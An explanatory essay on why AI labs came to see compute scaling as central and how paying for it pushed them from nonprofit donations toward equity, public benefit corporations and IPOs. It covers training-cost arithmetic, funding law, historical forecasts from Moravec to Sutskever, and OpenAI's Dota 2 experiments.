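# How AI labs came to see the importance of scale, and how paying for it changed who owns them

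## What scaling means and how a research lab can raise money

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a model by jointly increasing the number of adjustable values inside it, the amount of data it trains on, and the computing power used to train it. Scaling is expensive, and the way AI labs pay for it has changed a great deal. OpenAI, the lab that later released ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in its first few years (OpenAI, 2015). In 2026 two of its rivals raised record sums through initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the general public. SpaceX, a rocket company that had recently merged with the AI lab xAI, raised $75 billion in June (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI employees,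 closed an offering of about $93.5 billion in November (Anthropic, 2026).

The field went from the pledge to the stock market in eleven years. The explanation lies partly in what it costs to train a model and partly in what the law lets a lab offer the people who pay.

### What training costs in compute

These models are neural networks, which are very long sequences of multiplications and additions. The network multiplies by numbers called parameters, which start out more or less random. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

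The loss measures a model's error, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard version, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If it gave only one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

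Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to render images that can perform many multiplications at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. A large model needs a cluster of many chips working as one system, usually in a single data centre because communication over long distances wastes time. "Compute" can mean this hardware or the number of operations it performs, counted in FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations). The other inputs the paper lists are data, algorithms and skilled people, and a better algorithm can raise a model's abilities with no extra spending on chips.

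A short rule gives the compute that a training run needs:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training. To produce a prediction, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Kaplan and colleagues leave some things out of this count, including the table that converts tokens into numbers and the work of comparing each token with the others in the same passage. Leaving out the comparisons makes little difference when passages are short relative to the width of the network, but the error grows as they get longer.

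Take a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. The rule gives 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose that one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a round number chosen for illustration. The run then takes 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list almost the same case: 1 billion parameters, 20.2 billion tokens, 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (Kaplan and colleagues count in petaflop-days instead. One of those is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so this run is about 1.4 of them.)

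If the parameters and the tokens both increase 100-fold, compute rises 10,000-fold (100 × 100), to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the rule multiplies one by the other. The same chip would need about 95 years. A cluster of 1,000 such chips could do it in 35 days if every chip ran at full speed, though in practice some won't. The example is plausible, since it falls between two other rows in the list by Hoffmann and colleagues, for models of 67 billion and 175 billion parameters.

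Cost grows in the same way. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the small run costs about $170 and the large one about $1.7 million. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $176 million on the same assumptions. A lab that increases its budget 100 times gets only ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

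These figures cover one successful training run. They leave out failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries, and the cost of running the finished model for users. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, serving them has used as much compute as training did. A popular model therefore keeps costing money after training, although by then it may also be earning some.

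### What each kind of funder gets

A graduate student can come up with $170, but a lab that wants $176 million for a single run needs outside money, and the people who provide it will usually want something in return.

| Source of money | What the funder gets | Drawback for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | No financial return; perhaps a tax deduction or a board seat | The donor can stop giving |
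| Grant | A specified piece of work, with reports on it | The money has a set purpose and an end date |
| Equity | A claim on profits for as long as the company lasts, and usually a vote | Earlier owners hold a smaller part of the company |
| Debt | Repayment with interest, often with a claim on assets if the lab defaults | Payments fall due even if the research fails |
| Convertible note | Repayment with interest, or shares instead | A large block of ownership can change hands later |
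| Cloud credits | A customer that builds its systems on the provider's machines, sometimes with equity as well | The credits buy nothing except that provider's computing |
| Revenue | A product or service | The lab needs something to sell |

Debt lets a lab raise money without giving up ownership, but it suits borrowers with steady income or assets that a lender could seize, and a young research lab tends to have neither. If a project has a one-in-five chance of success and returns nothing if it fails, a lender would have to collect five times the loan in the successful case just to break even on average. Few loans have such terms, but a shareholder can accept those odds because the possible gain has no upper limit.

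Convertible notes are debt that can become equity, and converting them may transfer a very large share of a company's ownership. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes a company that needed capital and turned to two existing investors, who acquired convertible debt that would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85% if converted.

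### Why a nonprofit cannot sell shares

A nonprofit can use most of the sources in the table. It can take donations and grants, borrow, accept cloud credits and charge for its services. It cannot sell equity, because the rule that defines a nonprofit bars it from distributing profits to owners.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard account of that rule in 1980 and named it the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay its staff a reasonable wage, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Theories of why people start nonprofits differ a good deal, but Fisman and Hubbard (2003) observe in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* that they share the assumption that this constraint defines a nonprofit.

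Hansmann argued that accepting this handicap helps a nonprofit earn the trust of customers and donors who cannot check what they are paying for. A student can't easily judge a college's teaching in advance, and someone who gives money for famine relief abroad does not see the food arrive. An owner who keeps the profits could cut quality and pocket the difference. A nonprofit weakens that temptation because nobody may keep the profits, which gives customers a reason to prefer it. The nonprofit form has clear appeal for an AI lab that promises to benefit humanity, since outsiders have little means of checking that promise.

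CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) questions whether this explanation still holds. It points out that rankings now give students plenty of information about universities, and that most dental practices are for-profit even though patients know far less than the dentist. It offers an alternative explanation centred on an organisation's purpose. But the disagreement is about why nonprofits exist and succeed, not about how the constraint affects fundraising.

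People buy a share for the money they expect it to bring, either as dividends or as a higher price when they sell it. The later buyer pays that price because they in turn expect dividends or a takeover payment. An organisation that may never distribute a surplus can't offer investors any of these returns, so it has no shares to sell. Hansmann (1980), in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, argues that the tax exemption of nonprofits is best understood as compensation for the limits they face in raising capital. The exemption would help an AI lab little, because a lab that spends everything on chips and salaries has no income left to tax.

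The constraint doesn't apply to a company that the nonprofit owns, so a subsidiary can sell shares to investors while the nonprofit keeps control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it created such a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

### Public benefit corporations, profits and votes

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can issue shares and pay dividends like any other, but its directors have different duties. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets the directors of a conventional corporation consider workers or the public only as far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The directors of a PBC must instead balance the shareholders' financial interests,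 the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in the company's charter.

The duty is real but hard to enforce. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws promise more. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a member of the public who owns no shares cannot sue even if they believe an AI lab has abandoned its mission. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many investors could meet it.

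Even when a shareholder qualifies, the legal test is lenient toward directors. A balancing decision is proper if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide something "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The first ruling on these duties came in July 2026 and involved the company with the convertible debt, which was a PBC. Shareholders complained about how a committee of the board had negotiated the financing. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that this cannot be the sole aim in a PBC, and, as Simmerman and colleagues recount, it applied the lenient test and dismissed the claims. The ruling lets a PBC's board put its mission ahead of the highest price, but it also lets a board hand most of the company to its financiers, provided the directors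 were informed and disinterested.

PBC status also does not determine who chooses the directors. An ordinary share carries a right to profits and a right to vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing different classes of shares. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, the founder has a majority, 100 of the 190 votes, but a claim on only a tenth of the profits. Investors may even have a large claim on profits and no vote, or trustees may hold special shares that elect directors but pay nothing. Votes also matter for the mission, because Delaware in 2020 removed the requirement that a supermajority of shareholders approve a company's conversion into or out of PBC status, as Cooley notes.

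Ownership of a lab therefore includes at least two things, a financial stake and control, and a lab can give up much of the financial stake while keeping control.

### Two claims about why the labs changed

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it wrote that it had decided to scale "much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, supercomputers and staff. It later wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed far more compute and capital than donations could supply.

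This explanation combines two claims. One is that the people who founded these labs did not foresee how much computing power progress would take. Other researchers may have forecast this years earlier, or the founders may have expected to need more compute and misjudged only how soon. What researchers wrote before 2015 and what the founders budgeted for are more direct evidence of this than what anybody said afterwards.

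The other claim is that the need for capital changed who owns and controls the labs. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because a lab's leaders might want a for-profit structure for other reasons. In 2019, for example, OpenAI listed talented people alongside computing power among its needs, and a company that can give its employees shares has an advantage in hiring, whatever its chips cost. Better evidence comes from comparing labs that had similar costs but different owners, and from asking whether a rich parent company, loans or revenue could have covered those costs instead.

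Neither claim depends on the other. A lab in 2015 could have predicted exactly what its computing would cost and still have had no way to pay for it except by selling shares.

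## What researchers believed about computing power up to 2016

Researchers can underestimate what an AI system will cost in several ways. They may deny that compute matters much and look for better ideas instead. They may agree that it matters but underestimate how much compute progress will require. Or they may get the amount right but underestimate the price. Only those who deny that compute matters much have missed the importance of scale.

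### Raw power or missing ideas

The argument that AI needs more computing power dates back to at least May 1976, when Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, wrote in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human brain. He argued that this explained much of AI's disappointing progress.

Moravec estimated the gap in two ways. First, he compared a computer with human vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and he estimated that the visual system performs about a thousand simple operations on each, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10, a typical large computer in AI labs then, needed 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of a million pixels, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million (10,000 × 160). Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not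 apply every operation to every part of a picture. Second, he treated each of the brain's neurons, 40 billion by his count, as a switch that can flip a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, against at most 10 million for the PDP-10, a gap of at least 4 million times.

Moravec compared AI to flight. Designers with a weak engine have to get the aerodynamics almost perfect, but "with enough power anything will fly". They can refine the design once they have a crude aeroplane in the air. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try out competing programs that were still too slow to run. He thought his colleagues had once suspected that their machines were too small but had stopped saying so, partly out of wishful thinking and partly out of fear for their funding. He also accused them of snobbery, saying that many leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical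 physics and looked down on the suggestion that it was an engineering problem of scale.

Moravec's price forecast was far too optimistic. Electronics had become ten times cheaper every five years, but he expected prices to fall 100-fold in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that. A machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 would cost about $1,000 if bought in quantity, so the million needed to match a person would cost $1 billion in 1976 and only $1 million in 1986. A lab that accepted his whole argument in 1976 would therefore have set aside $1 million for computers and waited ten years. If prices had kept falling at the usual rate after 1986, the same power would have cost $1,000 by about 2001. But Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did not expect cheap machines of that kind until the 2020s, though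 he still held that AI improves at the pace of the hardware.

John McCarthy, who helped found AI and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could probably reach that level if somebody programmed them well enough.

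McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own numbers. If seeing takes a thousand operations per image and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he lacked only speed, he could demonstrate it by running the machine on a single picture for two days. He had no program that could do this, which suggests that he lacked the program as well. McCarthy conceded, though, that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power. His claim that the increase was unnecessary in principle is compatible with its being the practical way to get there.

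McCarthy still held this view three decades later. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He saw heavy computation as a sign of ignorance, arguing that chess programs examined millions of positions because their designers did not understand how people manage with so few. He thought the board game Go showed this ignorance more clearly, since Go programs still played very badly, and he expected AI research to overcome the weakness sooner or later. In 2016 DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google had bought in 2014, used new methods and a great deal of hardware to beat one of the world's best Go players. According to an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, DeepMind rented 5,000 GPUs for the project from another part of Google.

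Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, went further than McCarthy and expected neural networks' problems to get worse as researchers scaled them up. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, a report to the US Navy's research office, Minsky (1988) granted that early experiments with neural networks had needed "prodigious amounts of computation" that had only recently become available. But he expected that if a single network had to learn several different kinds of task, the tasks would interfere with each other, and more so in a larger network. He recalled that researchers had once hoped they would need to do little more than enlarge small networks until they became intelligent, and noted that none of those systems had got very far. Liu, in *The Perceptron Controversy*, calls this the "anti-scaling hypothesis" of Minsky and his co-author Seymour Papert.

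Minsky added that only the future would show who was right, and he turned out to be wrong on the point in dispute. A single language model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and larger models have generally done all of these better.

In 2007 Minsky told *Discover* magazine that AI had run out of "high-level thinkers". He thought that with five good programmers he could take three to five years to build the thinking machine described in his latest book. That is at most 25 person-years of work, or a few million dollars in salaries.

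In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec wrote that researchers' belief that their hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. This explains some of the disagreement, since a person who works on logic and a person who works on robot vision run into different limits. In 1976, Moravec wanted a million linked processors to run programs that people would still write by hand, and neither he nor McCarthy discussed how much computing power a machine would need to learn the program from examples.

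### Forecasts from 2008 and 2009

People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI also disagreed about what it would take to build it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the early AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later collected their posts and those of colleagues in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which lists the main subject as the likelihood of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody else can keep up.

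According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought one project with the right insights could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and he treated insight as scarcer than hardware.

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views have different implications for a lab's budget, though neither man was trying to forecast one. If a few people with the right insight can build advanced AI, a small nonprofit that lives on donations can afford to try. If progress comes from accumulated investment by many contributors, the organisations with the most capital have an advantage. Critics have since argued that the growth of compute in the following decade would have surprised anyone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 much more than anyone who believed Hanson.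 Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he would never have been surprised to see a working algorithm do better with more compute. This defence seems fair, but it shows only that he didn't deny that compute matters. He could still have underestimated how much of it a leading lab would need.

Shane Legg's forecast for human-level AI started from a prediction about hardware. According to Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Legg predicted that computers capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would be commonplace by 2020. He published his annual review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), on 7 December 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind. The post gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

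Legg explained how faster computers could help even when nobody knew the right algorithm. They let researchers search through more candidate programs, and they make less efficient programs good enough, so there are more acceptable answers to find. This is a good reply to McCarthy because it means compute can help researchers find the missing ideas.

His hardware forecast was optimistic. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on the standard ranking did so in 2022, and such machines are still far from commonplace. Even one of them would need about four years to complete the trillion-parameter training run that Hoffmann and colleagues projected.

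So at least one founder of a leading lab, Legg, had publicly tied progress to compute before the lab existed. But like Moravec, he was extrapolating a trend in which computers get faster and cheaper for everybody. That implied a lab mainly had to wait, and his forecast didn't account for the possibility that competitors might spend billions of dollars to avoid waiting.

### What the experiments showed

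Moravec and Legg argued from brains and price trends. Experiments on learning programs gave more direct evidence, although the early ones were about data.

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs published *Learning Curves*, which gave a formula for how a program's errors fall as it trains on more examples:

error ≈ a + b / nᵅ

Here n is the number of training examples and a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The researchers fitted a, b and the exponent α to the results of small experiments. Suppose, for example, that a is 1%, α is 0.5, and the program makes 5% errors after 10,000 examples. The part of the error that more data can remove is then 4%. With four times as many examples, that part halves to 2%, for a total error of 3%. With sixteen times as many, it halves again to 1%, for a total of 2%. Each further halving requires four times as much data, but the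 gains are predictable.

The formula was meant to save computing time. The Bell Labs team could train networks on up to 12,000 images of handwritten digits, extrapolate the curves to 60,000, and run the full training only on a network that looked likely to perform best. But each network has its own values of a, b and α, so a lab can't use the formula to predict how a network ten times larger would perform.

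In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Microsoft researchers Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested how much simple methods improved with more training data. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the training data was almost free. Most earlier work had used a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill used up to a billion. All four of their learning methods were still improving at a billion words. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their spending between better algorithms and more text.

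In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They had a collection of about a trillion words from the web, a million times as many as in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text from the 1960s. But the models they had in mind did little more than count how often words occur together, which takes far less arithmetic per word than a large neural network. A reader could therefore accept their argument and still expect computing to remain a small part of a lab's budget.

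In 2012, neural networks made computing power part of the debate again. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network, later known as AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. On this test, called ImageNet, an answer is wrong if the right category is not among the program's five best guesses. Bengio (2013) reports in *Deep Learning of Representations* that AlexNet cut the best error rate by about two-fifths, from 26.1% to 15.3%. It had about 60 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million labelled images. The researchers wrote that faster GPUs and larger datasets would be enough to improve it further.

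AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which sold for about $500 each. It was strong evidence that compute helps, and also a reason to think that the necessary compute was cheap.

AlexNet also shows how McCarthy could have been partly right. The computers of the 1970s may have been fast enough to run a good program, but they were far too slow to find one by training a network. Sorting one picture takes relatively little arithmetic once the network has its parameters. Finding the parameters took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and each image takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in use. Training therefore needed about 324 million times as much computation as sorting one picture (90 × 1.2 million × 3). If a 1970s computer could have sorted a picture in an hour, ignoring the problem of storing 60 million parameters, training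 the network on it would have taken about 37,000 years.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks at the University of Montreal, was already treating scale as a central problem in 2013. He wrote that models would need many more parameters as AI took on harder tasks, partly because understanding the world as well as people do takes far more knowledge than existing models could hold. He also pointed to experiments in which larger models systematically worked better, provided that researchers used techniques to stop them from memorising their training examples. GPUs had already made training ten to a hundred times faster, and he expected computing power to keep growing, mostly through machines that do many calculations at once.

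But Bengio did not think that a lab could make progress simply by buying more computing power. Training adjusts the parameters one step after another, which makes it hard to divide among machines. Google had spread training over thousands of machines but used them very inefficiently, because they had to keep exchanging parameter values. He also reported that he and Yann Dauphin had found diminishing returns from enlarging networks. With the number of training steps held fixed, they had measured how many training errors each added unit removed. In the largest networks, each added unit removed less than one error, so it helped less than if it had just memorised the answer to a single example.

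Bengio guessed from this that the compute needed for larger models would grow much faster than their size. He blamed the training methods and proposed new ones, including networks that use only the parts relevant to each input. So in 2013 a researcher could firmly believe in scale and still conclude that the field needed new ideas first.

### What OpenAI's founders expected

OpenAI's founders knew this work at first hand. Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, became the research director, and Bengio was an adviser.

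In May and June 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk the first plans for what became OpenAI. The emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, discuss pay, governance and regulation, but not computers. In May Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". He wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the researchers got "startup-like compensation" if it worked. In June he suggested starting with seven to ten people in a spare building.

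Greg Brockman and Sutskever gave their public reasons for making OpenAI a nonprofit in its founding announcement of December 2015, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). They wrote that the lab could concentrate on doing good because it had no financial obligations. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. If human-level AI came within reach, they wrote, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

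The founders also had a private reason, which was hiring. Brockman told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and that the message should appeal to researchers. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI. Musk doubted the legal form even before the launch, and in November 2015 he suggested a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit. His stated objection was that a nonprofit salary combined with Y Combinator stock would confuse people's incentives, and it did not concern the cost of computing.

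Musk proposed the $1 billion pledge in an email to Brockman. He said the lab needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. No released email shows that the figure came from an estimate of what the research would cost. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, which is better evidence of how much they thought they would need.

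OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion pledged. It reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. It also reports cloud computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. The total is at least $239 million, about a quarter of the pledge, and more than 40% of it was computing rather than cash.

The computing part is hard to value. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI three years of computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million. The $50 million that OpenAI counts from Microsoft is probably this discount, but OpenAI would never have paid the list price, so it saved less than that. Microsoft's draft also required OpenAI to try out Microsoft's software and promote it to other developers, but Microsoft dropped the requirement after Musk and Altman objected. Nine months after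 the launch, OpenAI's researchers already cared about a reliable supply of compute. Altman told Musk that OpenAI had originally wanted only donated spare capacity, but that "the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available".

In the first months, though, the pressing cost was salaries. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000 because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them all large counteroffers. If all nine founding members earned that much, their salaries came to about $2.5 million a year, or 0.25% of the pledge. Competitors paid more, much of it in shares. One researcher OpenAI was trying to hire earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google. OpenAI had no shares to offer, so it gave the founding team some of Y Combinator's and let recruits take bonuses in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. The lack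 of equity therefore made hiring harder well before OpenAI had a large computing bill.

Sutskever gave the clearest statement of what OpenAI believed about compute in an email on 19 February 2016. Musk had written that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts". Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". He wrote that massive clusters were "very worth getting" but played "a less important role", and added in brackets that "computers may be too slow, too, but we can't tell".

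OpenAI gave much the same account in December 2024, writing that it had at first expected progress to come mainly from the ideas of leading researchers and had thought large clusters mattered less. It was defending a plan to restructure and raise more capital at the time, so it had a reason to stress how much the cost had surprised it. But it had no such reason in 2016, when the email was written, so the email shows that the belief was real.

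Sutskever made a different mistake from McCarthy, who had thought existing computers were fast enough. Sutskever ranked clusters below ideas and admitted that he couldn't tell whether speed was the obstacle. That was reasonable at the time. The field's most famous result had come from two gaming graphics cards and depended on images that people had labelled by hand. Sutskever listed learning without labels among the unsolved problems and noted that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". No experiment had yet measured how much either would improve with more compute.

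The founders did not misjudge the price of computing the way Moravec had, because they were negotiating it with Microsoft. But they lacked an estimate of how much computing they would need. Sutskever began sending Musk such estimates in the summer of 2017.

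## The experiments of 2017 and 2018 that changed OpenAI's estimate

In February 2016 Sutskever had ranked computing clusters below ideas. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months, and that its projects were impossible without them, even in theory. In an email that OpenAI later published, he said this was because labs had found a new way to use a large cluster.

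A lab can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, but until recently a larger cluster had only let a lab run more experiments at once. Several research groups had now learned to combine hundreds of GPUs and ordinary processors in one experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than anything a single machine could do in a similar time. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to stop compute from being a constraint.

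### How labs split one training run across many chips

Training steps must run one after another, as Bengio had noted in 2013, but a lab can divide the work within a step. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, such as 256 photographs. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative amount to change each parameter to reduce the error. It then averages the gradients over the batch and changes the parameters once.

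The work of computing an average is easy to divide among GPUs. Each GPU holds its own copy of the network and computes the average gradient for its share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange results and compute the overall average. Every copy is updated with the same average, so the copies stay identical.

Two problems had limited this method. Machines exchanged values slowly, as Bengio had described, though faster connections reduce this delay. Keeping hundreds of chips busy also takes very large batches, which had tended to make networks train badly. Facebook researchers addressed the second problem in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), published in the same month as Sutskever's email. With 8,192 images in a batch instead of 256, a network takes 1/32 as many steps over the same data. The researchers made each step larger in proportion, after a warm-up period to keep early training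 stable. They trained a standard image network on ImageNet in one hour on 256 GPUs, with no loss of accuracy. Going from 8 GPUs to 256 gave about 90% of the ideal speed-up.

By November another team had cut the time to 15 minutes. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) compares three results for the same network: 29 hours on 8 GPUs, one hour on 256, and 15 minutes on 1,024. The comparison is rough because the teams used different software, but each run took about 250 GPU-hours, so at a fixed hourly price per GPU they would all have cost nearly the same. The run on 1,024 GPUs finished about a hundred times faster than the run on 8, but it required having all 1,024 available at once.

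This is why Sutskever thought academic labs were no longer roughly on par with companies. A university with eight GPUs could once train a network as large as Google's. Google's only advantage was that it could train more networks, which he did not think mattered much. After the change, a company with 800 GPUs could finish in a week an experiment that would take the university almost two years. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

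Adding chips to process more examples at once stops helping at some point. An average over a thousand examples gives a better direction than an average over ten, but once the direction is clear, more examples add little. McCandlish (2018) worked with OpenAI's Dota team on a measure of how much the direction varies between the examples in a batch. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* reports that this measure predicts the largest useful batch, which was tens of thousands of examples for ImageNet and millions for the video game Dota 2. The measure also rises as a network improves. So a lab can usefully spread a run over more chips when the task is harder, and later in training.

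### Dota 2 as an experiment

In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's program made about 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game, and it could not see most of the map. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that the team chose the game because existing methods seemed unable to solve it, and hoped this would force them to invent better ones.

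The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. It was rewarded mostly for winning and for things that help a player win, such as collecting gold. It usually played against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Both sides started with random parameters, so their heroes wandered aimlessly at first, but they were always evenly matched. Sutskever told Musk that self-play gets "something out of nothing". AlexNet had needed more than a million hand-labelled images, whereas a program that learns through self-play can generate as much experience as the lab's computers can simulate.

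OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one version of the game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) records the program's progress. In May, a weak player testing the program said he was improving faster than it was, but in early June it beat him. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional ranked above 99.99% of players. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at the game's annual championship. Sutskever had predicted in June that solving this version would take a month, but it took two.

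The win is weak evidence about compute, because OpenAI attributed the improvement to better algorithms and new features as well as scale. Players at the championship also played more than 1,000 games against the program and found three ways to beat it. One was to lead a crowd of computer-controlled units around the map until the program's tower fell. OpenAI planned to start on the five-player game by imitating human players, and had downloaded 5.8 million expert games to do so.

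In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, which learned entirely from self-play, had started to beat amateur teams at Dota 2. It trained on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Researchers, including OpenAI's own, had generally believed that such long games would require fundamentally new methods, such as learning to break a task into smaller goals. OpenAI used an enlarged version of an existing algorithm, and wrote that its success was "contrary to our own expectations". This is believable, because ten months earlier OpenAI had published a plan to imitate human games, which the system turned out not to need.

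OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018. The team kept training it, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the total compute at about 770 petaflop-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The network had only 159 million parameters, less than three times as many as AlexNet, and most of the compute went into the roughly 45,000 years of play it learned from. At the peak the team divided each batch among 1,536 GPUs.

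OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The games used a restricted form of Dota, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and the system relied on hand-written rules to choose which items to buy.

OpenAI attributed its victory over the champions, OG, after the losses of 2018, to eight times more training compute, which implies that the losing version used about 100 petaflop-days. But after the match the team used the final code and settings to train a new network, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun used about 150 petaflop-days, only about one and a half times as much as the losing version, and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Much of the other compute behind the victory was used for training while the team was still changing the code, the network and the game, which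 it did more than twenty times in ten months. This work took about four times as much compute as training Rerun, and a lab has to include such work in its budget.

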